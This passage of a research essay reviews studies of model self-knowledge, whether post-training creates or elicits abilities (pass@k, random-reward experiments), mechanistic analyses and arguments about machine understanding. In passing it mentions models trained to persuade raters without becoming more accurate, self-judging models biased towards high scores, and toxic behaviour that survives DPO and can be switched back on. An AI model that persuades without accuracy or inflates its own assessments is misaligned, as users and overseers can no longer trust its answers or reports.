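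So Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same design and about the same ability but different training text. The informative questions are those that only one of them got right, since general difficulty is the same for both:

| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average prediction for itself | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average prediction for itself | 40.9% | 47.7% |

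Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer. If the predictions had reflected only a general level of difficulty common to both models, the two rows would have shown the same pattern. But the differences are only 5 to 7 percentage points, and both models predicted less than a 50% chance of being right on questions they got right.

A further experiment tested whether a model can predict its own successes better than another model can. The researchers trained both A and B to predict A's successes, and both to predict B's. B predicted its own successes better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two models predicted A's successes equally well (0.863 for each). The confidence scores seem to contain a little information specific to each model and a great deal that another model could learn from its record.

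If the chatbot sends the patient to a pharmacist at the right times, she has no reason to care whether it consulted its own state or learned which drug questions are hard. The difference matters for the claim that the model knows something about itself. It could also matter for safety, because an observer who can predict a model's errors from the question doesn't need to rely on the model's own assessment.

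In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on behaviour instead of correctness. They trained a model to predict simple features of its own response to a prompt, such as a particular character in it, without writing the response out. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, and when the researchers changed that behaviour with further training, its predictions changed too. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such as those requiring longer responses.

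This is better evidence of privileged access than the trivia results, though the access may be ordinary. A network that can compute its next word can probably compute a feature of that word in nearly the same way, just as a person can work out what she would answer by answering silently. The evidence also concerns only what the model would say. Even if a model predicted perfectly that it would say "ibuprofen is safe", that prediction would not establish whether the claim is true, because that depends on the drugs.

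Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect a change in their own internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added it to the network while the model was processing an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so someone reading the conversation could not have detected it. The best model detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials at the most favourable settings, and false alarms were rare.

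Adding the pattern for a concept also makes words about it more likely, so a model might name the concept without having detected anything. Lindsey therefore looked for cases in which the model reported something unusual before it had written the word, and could not have inferred the injection from its own text. These successes are hard to explain as reading or guesswork, but they were a minority even under conditions that Lindsey had tuned, and the injected patterns are unlike anything in normal use. A model that sometimes detects an injected concept may still not use its internal state to set how confident it sounds about ibuprofen.

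## Testing whether training added ability or brought it out

Zhang and colleagues claimed that their base model could evaluate its own answers before they trained it further. Researchers make similar claims about most of what post-training improves, including conversation and competition mathematics. If they are right, a developer may be able to bring out an ability with a better prompt or a little training, and so may someone who wants a dangerous ability. If training adds the ability instead, tests of the base model won't reveal what later versions can do.

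### Accessible support

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce within a realistic budget of samples, search and further training. Training elicits a capability when it makes behaviours already in this set more reliable, and creates one when it brings new behaviours into the set. The definition needs a budget because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A base model could therefore in principle write any text, including a correct proof of every provable theorem, so without a budget no training would count as creating a capability.

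Some behaviours in the set come up in ordinary use, while others appear only once in many samples. Behaviours at the edge of the set are behind what Li and Liu call a barrier, which means the model can reach them only through a series of unlikely intermediate steps, as in a long proof or a job that needs several software tools. Li and Liu also describe behaviours with zero probability, but these are a limiting case for a network that uses softmax.

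A higher score after training doesn't show whether training added an ability or brought out one the model already had. Suppose the score on a set of problems rises from 2% to 75%. Two different changes could produce those scores. The base model might have solved every problem once in 50 attempts, in which case training made a rare behaviour common, as the KL-regularised optimum does when the penalty is small enough. Or it might have solved 2% of the problems every time and never solved the rest in a million attempts, in which case training made the model able to solve another 73% of the problems.

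The type of training also doesn't show whether ability was added or brought out, though people often describe supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Li and Liu point out that the examples for fine-tuning can come from a stronger model or a long search, so the trained model may learn things it would never have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only reweight outputs the model could already produce.

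The definition also has to specify a number of samples. An answer with a probability of one in 100,000 is out of reach with 1,000 samples and within reach with a million. Li and Liu don't find a natural threshold between luck and ability, but under their definition, anyone who claims that training created an ability must at least state how many samples they allowed.

### Learning to converse from a few examples

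The case that training brings out existing ability is strongest for following instructions. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. They took the examples from question-and-answer forums or wrote them themselves, varying the prompts but keeping the answers in one helpful style. InstructGPT was trained on far more data. Yet human judges rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, a later OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time, and equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

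Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from its first training on text, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model medicine or history, so that knowledge must have come from earlier training. The hypothesis also fits the finding that people preferred InstructGPT's small model to the much larger GPT-3.

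Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, left out the training. They put a short description of a helpful assistant and three example exchanges before each question, and good base models then answered about as well as some chatbots built on them. They also went through chatbots' answers token by token and checked what the base model would have written next. At more than three quarters of positions, both models had the same first choice. The differences were mostly in style, such as greetings, linking phrases and disclaimers.

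The token count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base model always continued from text that the chatbot had written. A few tokens can also determine what follows. In the sentence "Ibuprofen is not safe with warfarin", a base model might agree with the chatbot on every token except "not".

These tests probably also measured style more than substance. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated the results highly, but more targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style and little of its accuracy. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base models and chatbots is superficial but argues that this may not be true of reasoning. A model can pick up a polite tone from three examples more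 easily than it can learn to do a long calculation. To test whether a base model can already do the calculation, researchers need to look at many attempts.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample has a probability $p$ of being correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ of those samples would include a correct one:

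$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 10 samples are correct, there are 252 ways to choose five of the samples, and 56 of these contain no correct answer. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 78%. Putting $p$ = 20% into the first formula gives 67%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second.

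| Attempts per problem ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

A user who asks once is much better off with the trained model. But given 256 attempts, the base model can solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one. Training brought out the base model's existing ability to solve that problem, but removed its ability to solve the other within 256 attempts.

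GRPO can produce this pattern. If it draws eight answers per problem, all eight will be wrong 85% of the time on the second problem, and the model learns nothing from those attempts. Meanwhile, updates from the first problem may make correct solutions to the second even rarer.

### Base models overtaking trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within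 128 attempts than its trained version.

Tests on programming and on questions about images gave similar results. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily. On AIME 2024, a set of hard math contest problems, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't.

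Yue and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap between the trained models and their base models. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave much the same results. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped only slightly. Raising the temperature, so that the trained model's answers were as varied as the base model's, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Adding a KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point.

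Distillation, which trains a model on another model's solutions, had a different effect. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by its stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting model beat the base model at every number of attempts. So Yue and colleagues' test can detect new abilities gained from a stronger model's solutions.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model's distribution already contained every reasoning path the trained model used. They base this partly on the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, which they checked on only two problems with 16 answers each. The pass@k curves are much better evidence, but they come from open models and fairly short training runs. The paper leaves open whether much more training would change the result.

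### Gains from random rewards

Another test is to train a model with rewards that contain no information about the right answers. If the model still improves, the rewards can't have taught it how to solve the problems.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Spurious Rewards*. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. So most of the improvement on this test didn't depend on knowing which answers were right. But Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer contest.

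Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping in GRPO, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the usual limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit, because no probability can exceed 1. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most often. For Qwen, this includes reasoning in the style of a computer program, which happens to work well on mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise reports that clipping makes a model's output less varied under random rewards, but treats this as a stabilising effect that can also lock in poor solutions.

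Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems that weren't in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training leads the model to use memorised answers it wasn't using before. If so, some of the "ability" that random rewards bring out is closer to retrieving stored replies, as Blockhead does, than to doing mathematics. A third explanation is that stronger models give fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

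*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that none of these is the whole explanation. The researchers used newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model can have memorised, and versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training on text. One version came from the end of the main training, after nearly 4 trillion tokens, and another from 5 billion tokens later, when the developers had switched to more carefully chosen data. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were identical, something about the network itself must account for the difference.

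In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the instruction probably brought out a general habit of working through problems, which some of the random updates then strengthened.

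The highest figures warrant caution because they come from the best of 32 runs. Picking the best run requires scoring them all against correct answers, which reintroduces the information the random rewards left out. The average gains don't have this problem but are much smaller. In one condition, the later OLMo version reached 80% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average.

Mao and colleagues also trained models with correct rewards. Two OLMo versions both started at 3.5% accuracy, but in their best runs one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. A model's starting score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will gain from training, and a developer who compared only starting scores would have judged the two versions equally able.

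### Results that favour new abilities

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia tested whether Yue and colleagues' training runs had been too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Runs this long tend to break down. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one run in which results on programming contests suddenly collapsed, and others in which progress stopped and the KL divergence jumped. The remedy was to make the current policy the new reference model and restart the optimiser, so that the KL penalty no longer pulled the policy back towards a distant starting point.

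On some mathematics tests, the ProRL model's results with many attempts stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but on other tasks they kept rising. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that these gains came on tasks where the starting model did poorly, specifically puzzles with two-dimensional patterns of letters. However, the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can extend the abilities of such a model, but not necessarily those of a base model.

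*RL Grokking Recipe* itself reports a more dramatic example, using a family of programming puzzles unlike ordinary training data, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. It had failed all 12,800 attempts before this training, so its average success rate then was probably below one in 4,000. More attempts might still have produced a solution, but it is hard to describe this change as making a common behaviour slightly more common.

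*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, tested this question on agents. It trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model that had already been post-trained, to search large collections of documents, and scored the best of up to 16 attempts at writing biomedical reports. After three rounds of training, the average best score was higher for every number of attempts, and the trained model's best of two attempts scored higher on average than the original model's best of 16.

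The KARL team also sorted training questions for another search task by whether the original model solved them in all, some or none of 16 attempts. They trained only on the questions it solved in some attempts. The trained model then solved, at least once, 37.2% of the questions that the original model had never solved. The team takes this as direct evidence of new ability, but 16 failed attempts are too few to show that the original model couldn't solve a question. If it had a 3% chance of solving each of these questions per attempt, it would also have solved 39% of them at least once in another 16 attempts. The team could easily have checked this by running the original model again. Training clearly helped, since 33.3% of the partly solved questions became fully solved and only 6.4% of the fully solved ones stopped being so, but it could have done this by bringing out ability the model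 already had.

A further experiment suggests that the model mainly learned to summarise better. Long searches don't fit in its working text, so it regularly summarises what it has found. Accuracy was 44% when the original model did both the searching and the summarising. It rose to 54% when the trained model did only the summarising, to 46% when it did only the searching, and to 57% when it did both. A test of searching alone would have missed most of the gain.

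Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suspected that the usual order of training caused the loss of rare solutions. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and tried reinforcement learning on versions saved along the way. On the version saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school word problems from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 rose as well. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised single-attempt accuracy, but pass@32 fell slightly. They conclude that rare solutions are lost only when reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning.

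Yue and colleagues' mathematics results don't fit that conclusion, because most of those models had gone straight from base model to reinforcement learning. The number of attempts may explain part of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the trained ones, and Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. Bansal and colleagues' earliest checkpoints were also unreliable. Some runs failed to improve, and the figures for these checkpoints come from runs that worked. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the original training increased the gains from reinforcement learning far more than making the model four times larger.

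The cleanest experiment on what a model needs beforehand is by Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*. It uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit (going back to 0 after 9). Each problem requires two to four operations, with both kinds included. Starting from 12345, for example, moving and then adding gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught small models different parts of this task, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning with a reward only for completely correct solutions. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were as follows:

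| Taught beforehand | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Moving only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 19.2% → 86.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

A model that could perform both operations perfectly still learned nothing if it never produced a full solution, because it never got a reward. Once a model produced a few solutions, reinforcement learning enabled it to solve many more problems within 64 attempts. Gemma-3-1B improved even though it had solved none of the test problems before training. But Qu checked the training problems and found that the model had already solved 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for it to start learning.

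Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to work with, so in one sense it always starts from what the model can already do. But Qu's result suggests that it can turn success on a few problems into a method that works on many others, including ones the model had almost no chance of solving. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found something similar when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After training, the model could find short solutions in 16 attempts that the original model rarely produced in 1,024. It had learned to combine several steps into one, and it could use these shortcuts with different variables and in one type of problem that training had never required.

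The studies differ most in where they started and how many attempts they allowed:

| Study | Starting point | Most attempts | Problems within reach after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mostly base models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 1,024 | Fewer |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* | Post-trained, 4 billion | 128 | From none to all |
| *KARL* | Post-trained search agent | 16 | More |
| Bansal and colleagues | Early base models, 1 billion | 32 | More, or slightly fewer after fine-tuning |
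| Qu | Small models taught parts of a task | 64 | More, if any solutions appeared in training |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | More |

### What pass@k misses

With enough attempts, a model will usually get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Of the 25 hardest school problems that the base model ever solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The same was true of five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Lucky guesses can't explain their main result, especially on coding problems, where a program has to pass a full set of tests, but six AIME problems is a small sample.

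Stopping after too few attempts causes the opposite error. In the two-problem example, someone who sampled only four attempts would have concluded that training had expanded what the model could do. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) infers new reasoning patterns in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because the trained versions kept their lead up to 16 attempts, but the lead might have disappeared at 200.

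Pass@k also depends on how the researcher prompts the model. Yue and colleagues gave base models each question without examples, and the models often wrote nonsense. Bansal and colleagues put eight worked examples before each question. If a base model fails only because the format is unfamiliar, it will look less able than it is, and training that teaches the format will seem to have added an ability.

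*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that the pass@k formula contains only the probability of a correct answer. A model that always uses the same proof and one that uses ten different proofs get the same pass@k if they are right equally often. Rath and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways, with GRPO and by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct answers. In all three runs of each method, GRPO made the model's answers less varied and fine-tuning made them more varied. Even among correct solutions, the wording after GRPO was about 15% less diverse. Yet pass@32 on school problems was essentially the same, at 96.9% for GRPO and 97.2% for fine-tuning.

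The same limitation can hide new abilities. If a model already solves a problem by trial and error and training teaches it a general method, its pass@256 might not change. To detect the difference, a researcher would have to read the solutions or test the method on other problems, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did.

Rath and colleagues also show how easy it is to mistake a smaller loss for a gain. On hard competition problems, the starting model did at least as well as both its GRPO-trained and fine-tuned versions at every number of attempts. So when GRPO did better than fine-tuning with one attempt, it had only done less damage. Many announcements compare a new model with its competitors, but that can't show what training added.

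Developers of closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 don't release the base models. Outsiders therefore can't sample a base model 1,000 times on a problem that the finished model solves, which is the comparison needed for the strongest models of 2026. *KARL* comes closest among these studies. It compares its agent, which matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the team's search tests when it combined ten attempts, with the model the agent was trained from. But that starting model already had extensive post-training, so the comparison doesn't show what the original base model could do.

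Pass@k also depends on someone being able to recognise the right answer. If a base model gave correct advice about warfarin once in 256 attempts, a patient would have no way to pick out that answer. Training that made the advice reliable would only have elicited an ability by Li and Liu's definition, but the patient could not safely have used the model's advice without it.

### Looking inside the network

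Researchers can also directly compare the networks before and after training. If training only brings out an ability, the base model should already contain the mechanism behind it.

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) found such a case in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave Llama-7B short texts that put objects into labelled boxes and asked what a particular box contained. Versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, an unrelated task, did better than the original. The researchers traced which parts of the original network performed the box task and found that the fine-tuned versions used essentially the same parts. They then copied internal activity from a fine-tuned network into the original, one part at a time, and the original improved, so fine-tuning had made an existing mechanism work better.

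Training can also leave an unwanted ability in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic. Before training, they found directions in the network's internal activity that make toxic words more likely. After training, the parts of the network that produce these directions were almost unchanged, but small shifts elsewhere kept the network from activating those parts. When the researchers strengthened a few connections that activate them, the toxic language came back. In Chomsky's terms, DPO had changed the model's performance but left its competence largely unchanged.

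Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the elicitation view of reasoning in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, using a hybrid model. A base model wrote the text, and the researchers adjusted its internal activity to prompt particular kinds of steps, such as checking an earlier result. A model trained for reasoning decided when to do this. Adjusting about 12% of the tokens recovered up to 91% of the difference between the two models' scores on mathematics. The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps. But deciding when to check a result is a large part of being good at mathematics, and the base model didn't do that part, so elicitation doesn't explain the whole improvement.

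These experiments explain particular behaviours in fairly small models. They can show that a mechanism existed before training, which pass@k can only suggest. Showing that a mechanism is new is much harder, because a researcher who finds nothing in the base model may have looked in the wrong place. For example, some of Qu's models learned the adding operation only from combined examples and used it correctly inside full solutions, yet failed almost every time when asked to do it alone.

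### Where each verdict fits

Elicitation better explains conversational style, answer format and ordinary refusals. The base model produces these behaviours when prompted well, small datasets are enough to train them, and evidence from the internals of DPO-trained models also supports elicitation. Elicitation also better explains the gains from many short reinforcement-learning runs on mathematics problems with a single right answer, particularly in Qwen models, where random rewards can produce much of the improvement.

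It is more plausible that training added ability when it brought in something from outside the model. Distillation does this most directly, because the student model copies solutions it might never have found. Reinforcement learning can also add ability when a problem breaks down into steps the model can already perform and the developer arranges for early successes, either by providing a few examples that combine the steps or by training in stages. Training on long tasks with tools probably adds ability too, since a search result can supply a fact the network never stored, but the evidence from *KARL* doesn't yet rule out that the training only brought out existing ability.

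Any of these could explain a chatbot's advice about warfarin. If the base model's training text covered the drug's interaction with ibuprofen, training on human preferences may be enough to make the chatbot mention the danger every time. If the text didn't cover it, even months of ratings may teach the model little pharmacology, unless one of its answers happens to be right and a rater knows enough to pick it. Adding a medical textbook to the training text, or letting the chatbot look the drugs up, would help more.

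## What a training history shows about understanding

Someone who understands why warfarin and ibuprofen are a bad combination can explain the risk, recognise it in a new patient and see what it implies for aspirin. People often judge whether a chatbot understands in this sense by how its developers trained it. Some conclude that it can't, because training only taught it to predict text, and others that it must, because training rewarded right answers. People also cite a model's judgements of its own work and its statements about itself as evidence, but training shaped those too.

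### Trained only to predict text or please raters

1. Training changed the network only to make it better at predicting text or at producing answers that raters like.
2. A network can get better at both without understanding anything, by learning which words go together and which answers people approve.
3. So the finished model does not understand what it writes.

This argument is strongest if it concludes only that such a history gives no reason to credit the model with understanding, so anyone who does needs other evidence. Some post-training results fit this well. Wen and colleagues' models became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, as you would expect of systems that had learned only what people approve of. Millière and Buckner accept a similar burden of proof when they treat Blockhead as the default hypothesis.

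They object to a bolder claim, that a model can't have some mental capacity because it is merely doing statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. They call this the redescription fallacy. A piano can be described as hammers striking strings, yet it can produce harmony, and describing brain activity as neurons firing doesn't show that brains can't think. Such an argument works only with evidence that a system of the kind described can't have the capacity.

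The three steps above don't quite commit this fallacy, because they start from the goal of training rather than a low-level description of the network. Millière and Buckner reply to this version that a model's objective, architecture, size and training data often don't settle what it can do. An objective rewards a result, and different mechanisms can produce the same result. They cite networks that had already reached high accuracy on their training examples. Further training on the same objective could make the networks' internal computations more tree-like, and they then did much better on new examples that depended on hierarchical rules.

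The second step is also much more plausible for some texts than for others. Word patterns are enough to predict "help" after "Thank you for your". But a network that represents what drugs do might be better at predicting how a case report about an unusual mixture of them ends, and training would then favour that representation. Even *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), a sceptical paper, questions whether there is anything "mere" about next-word prediction when the text covers nearly all recorded human thought. Natural selection favoured only survival and reproduction, yet people understand prime numbers. This doesn't show that a given model understands, but it means that the training objective can't rule it out.

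The training history is more useful for predicting a model's mistakes. OpenAI told its labellers to reward humility, and InstructGPT then hedged about a cannonball hitting a pumpkin. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory implied that training on preferences could make a model overconfident, and in their Mistral comparison it did. The systematicity paper used artificial languages to test a method that trains a network on many small tasks so that it learns to pick up new rules quickly. Millière and Buckner had earlier cited this method as a success, with accuracy and errors similar to people's. But the systematicity paper found that a network could interpret one string correctly and fail on a slightly modified one, and that small changes to the distribution of training tasks could produce plainly unsystematic models.

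A sceptic who knows how a chatbot was trained knows which questions to test it with. For drug advice, these are questions about rare drugs that websites hardly mention, and questions where the reassuring answer is wrong.

### Rewarded for correct answers

1. Training rewarded the model for correct answers about a subject.
2. The model now answers questions about that subject correctly.
3. Anything that can do this understands the subject.
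4. So the model understands the subject.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against a general form of the third step, the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. His counterexample is a machine now called Blockhead. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so programmers could in principle list every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with what the two parties have typed so far, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of everything it says.

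He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. A performance that only copies someone else's intelligence is misleading evidence of the performer's own. A lookup table used as the policy in reinforcement learning would get full marks on every question, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether they were copied.

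Real models can't be lookup tables for whole conversations, though. On Block's rough figures, there are $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. Language models have up to about $10^{12}$ parameters. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence. But anyone assessing a real chatbot can take its size into account. If it gives sensible answers across a wide range of new conversations, it must be using a method that needs less storage than a lookup table.

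This might still fall short of understanding. Block suggests that a program with a smaller stock of prepared replies and a bag of tricks might converse as well as most people. He takes the tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If you mentioned your father, it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

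Block also rejects the idea that a machine's intelligence must belong to whoever built it. A machine with general methods of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do, however much their parents taught them. So being shaped by people's ratings doesn't count against a chatbot's intelligence, which depends on whether the chatbot works out its answers or echoes them.

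Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested the step from correct answers to understanding directly. They start from why exams work for people. Someone who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will usually give that definition and write poems with the same fault, so asking for the definition exposes the error. In their notation, an interpretation $f$ of a concept labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, $f^*$ is the correct interpretation, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains all the interpretations that people could have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions for which

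$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

Only a person who has the concept right can answer all the exam questions correctly. But if a model can misinterpret concepts in ways that people don't, passing the same exam doesn't guarantee that it understands the concept. For example, it might define a haiku correctly and then write one with 5, 8 and 5 syllables. Researchers call such cases potemkins, after the fake villages.

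They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. About 211 of the 224 definitions were correct. The models then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it did or didn't qualify. For concepts that the models had defined correctly, the results were:

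| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the error rate because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled it so that random guessing would score 1. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. The objection is reasonable for classification, but the post also halves the other two rates, which the researchers hadn't doubled.

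The post's better criticism is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, and many people who know what a sonnet is would struggle to write one. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make. The post's author also doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, but without a human comparison nobody knows how much of the gap between defining a concept and applying it is peculiar to models.

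The researchers also tried a harder exam that required several correct classifications as well as a definition, but it predicted understanding only modestly better. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with an independent 5% chance of error on each question would fail that standard 40% of the time.

Some failures may come from a limit on performance, since rhymes and syllables depend on sound, which a model that processes tokens can't access directly. That wouldn't explain mistakes in game theory. The experiment also didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show that rewarding correct answers caused the gap. It does show that a good definition from these models doesn't reliably indicate that they can use the concept.

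The seven models all came out by early 2025, and there seems to be no published repeat with models from 2026. The closest recent test, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), is rather different. Models had to find the rules of invented physical worlds and organise them into a system. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. With so few trials, the ranking means little, but the kinds of failure are informative. GPT-5.5 got the content of the rules right every time, but failed three trials because the set as a whole was bloated, redundant or missing required links between rules. That looks like a failure to organise knowledge, which a single pass mark would not show.

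### Judging its own answers

1. The model judges its own answers by some standard, and its verdicts are often right.
2. Judging by a standard requires grasping it.
3. So the model grasps the standard.

Someone who can mark unfamiliar answers, explain their faults and fix them seems to know what makes an answer good. A student who only copied an exam from an answer key couldn't do this.

But a spellchecker also judges text by a standard, and nobody thinks it understands spelling. A model's verdict is an output that training can shape like any other. In the Meta-Rewarding project, for example, training biased the model towards giving high scores. A defender of the argument should therefore require more than verdicts that are usually right. The verdicts should also change when the answer's quality changes, stay the same when only its tone or position changes, and be right in cases where the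 people who supplied the training data were wrong. CriticGPT partly met the last condition when it found errors in data that raters had called flawless.

Consistent self-assessment may be necessary for understanding even if it isn't sufficient. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, Claude 3.5 in about 30%, and o3-mini in fewer than 2%. In another test, models answered questions they had written themselves and then graded the answers. o3-mini's verdict differed from the expected one about 33% of the time, and Claude 3.5's only 18% of the time. If both tests measured how well a model grasps its concepts, the same models should have done well on both.

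In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins. When asked to grade that answer, Claude marked it wrong. The researchers call their figures a lower bound on misunderstanding because the test misses wrong answers that the model marks correct. But the test also counts ordinary slips as misunderstanding, and people make such slips about family relationships too.

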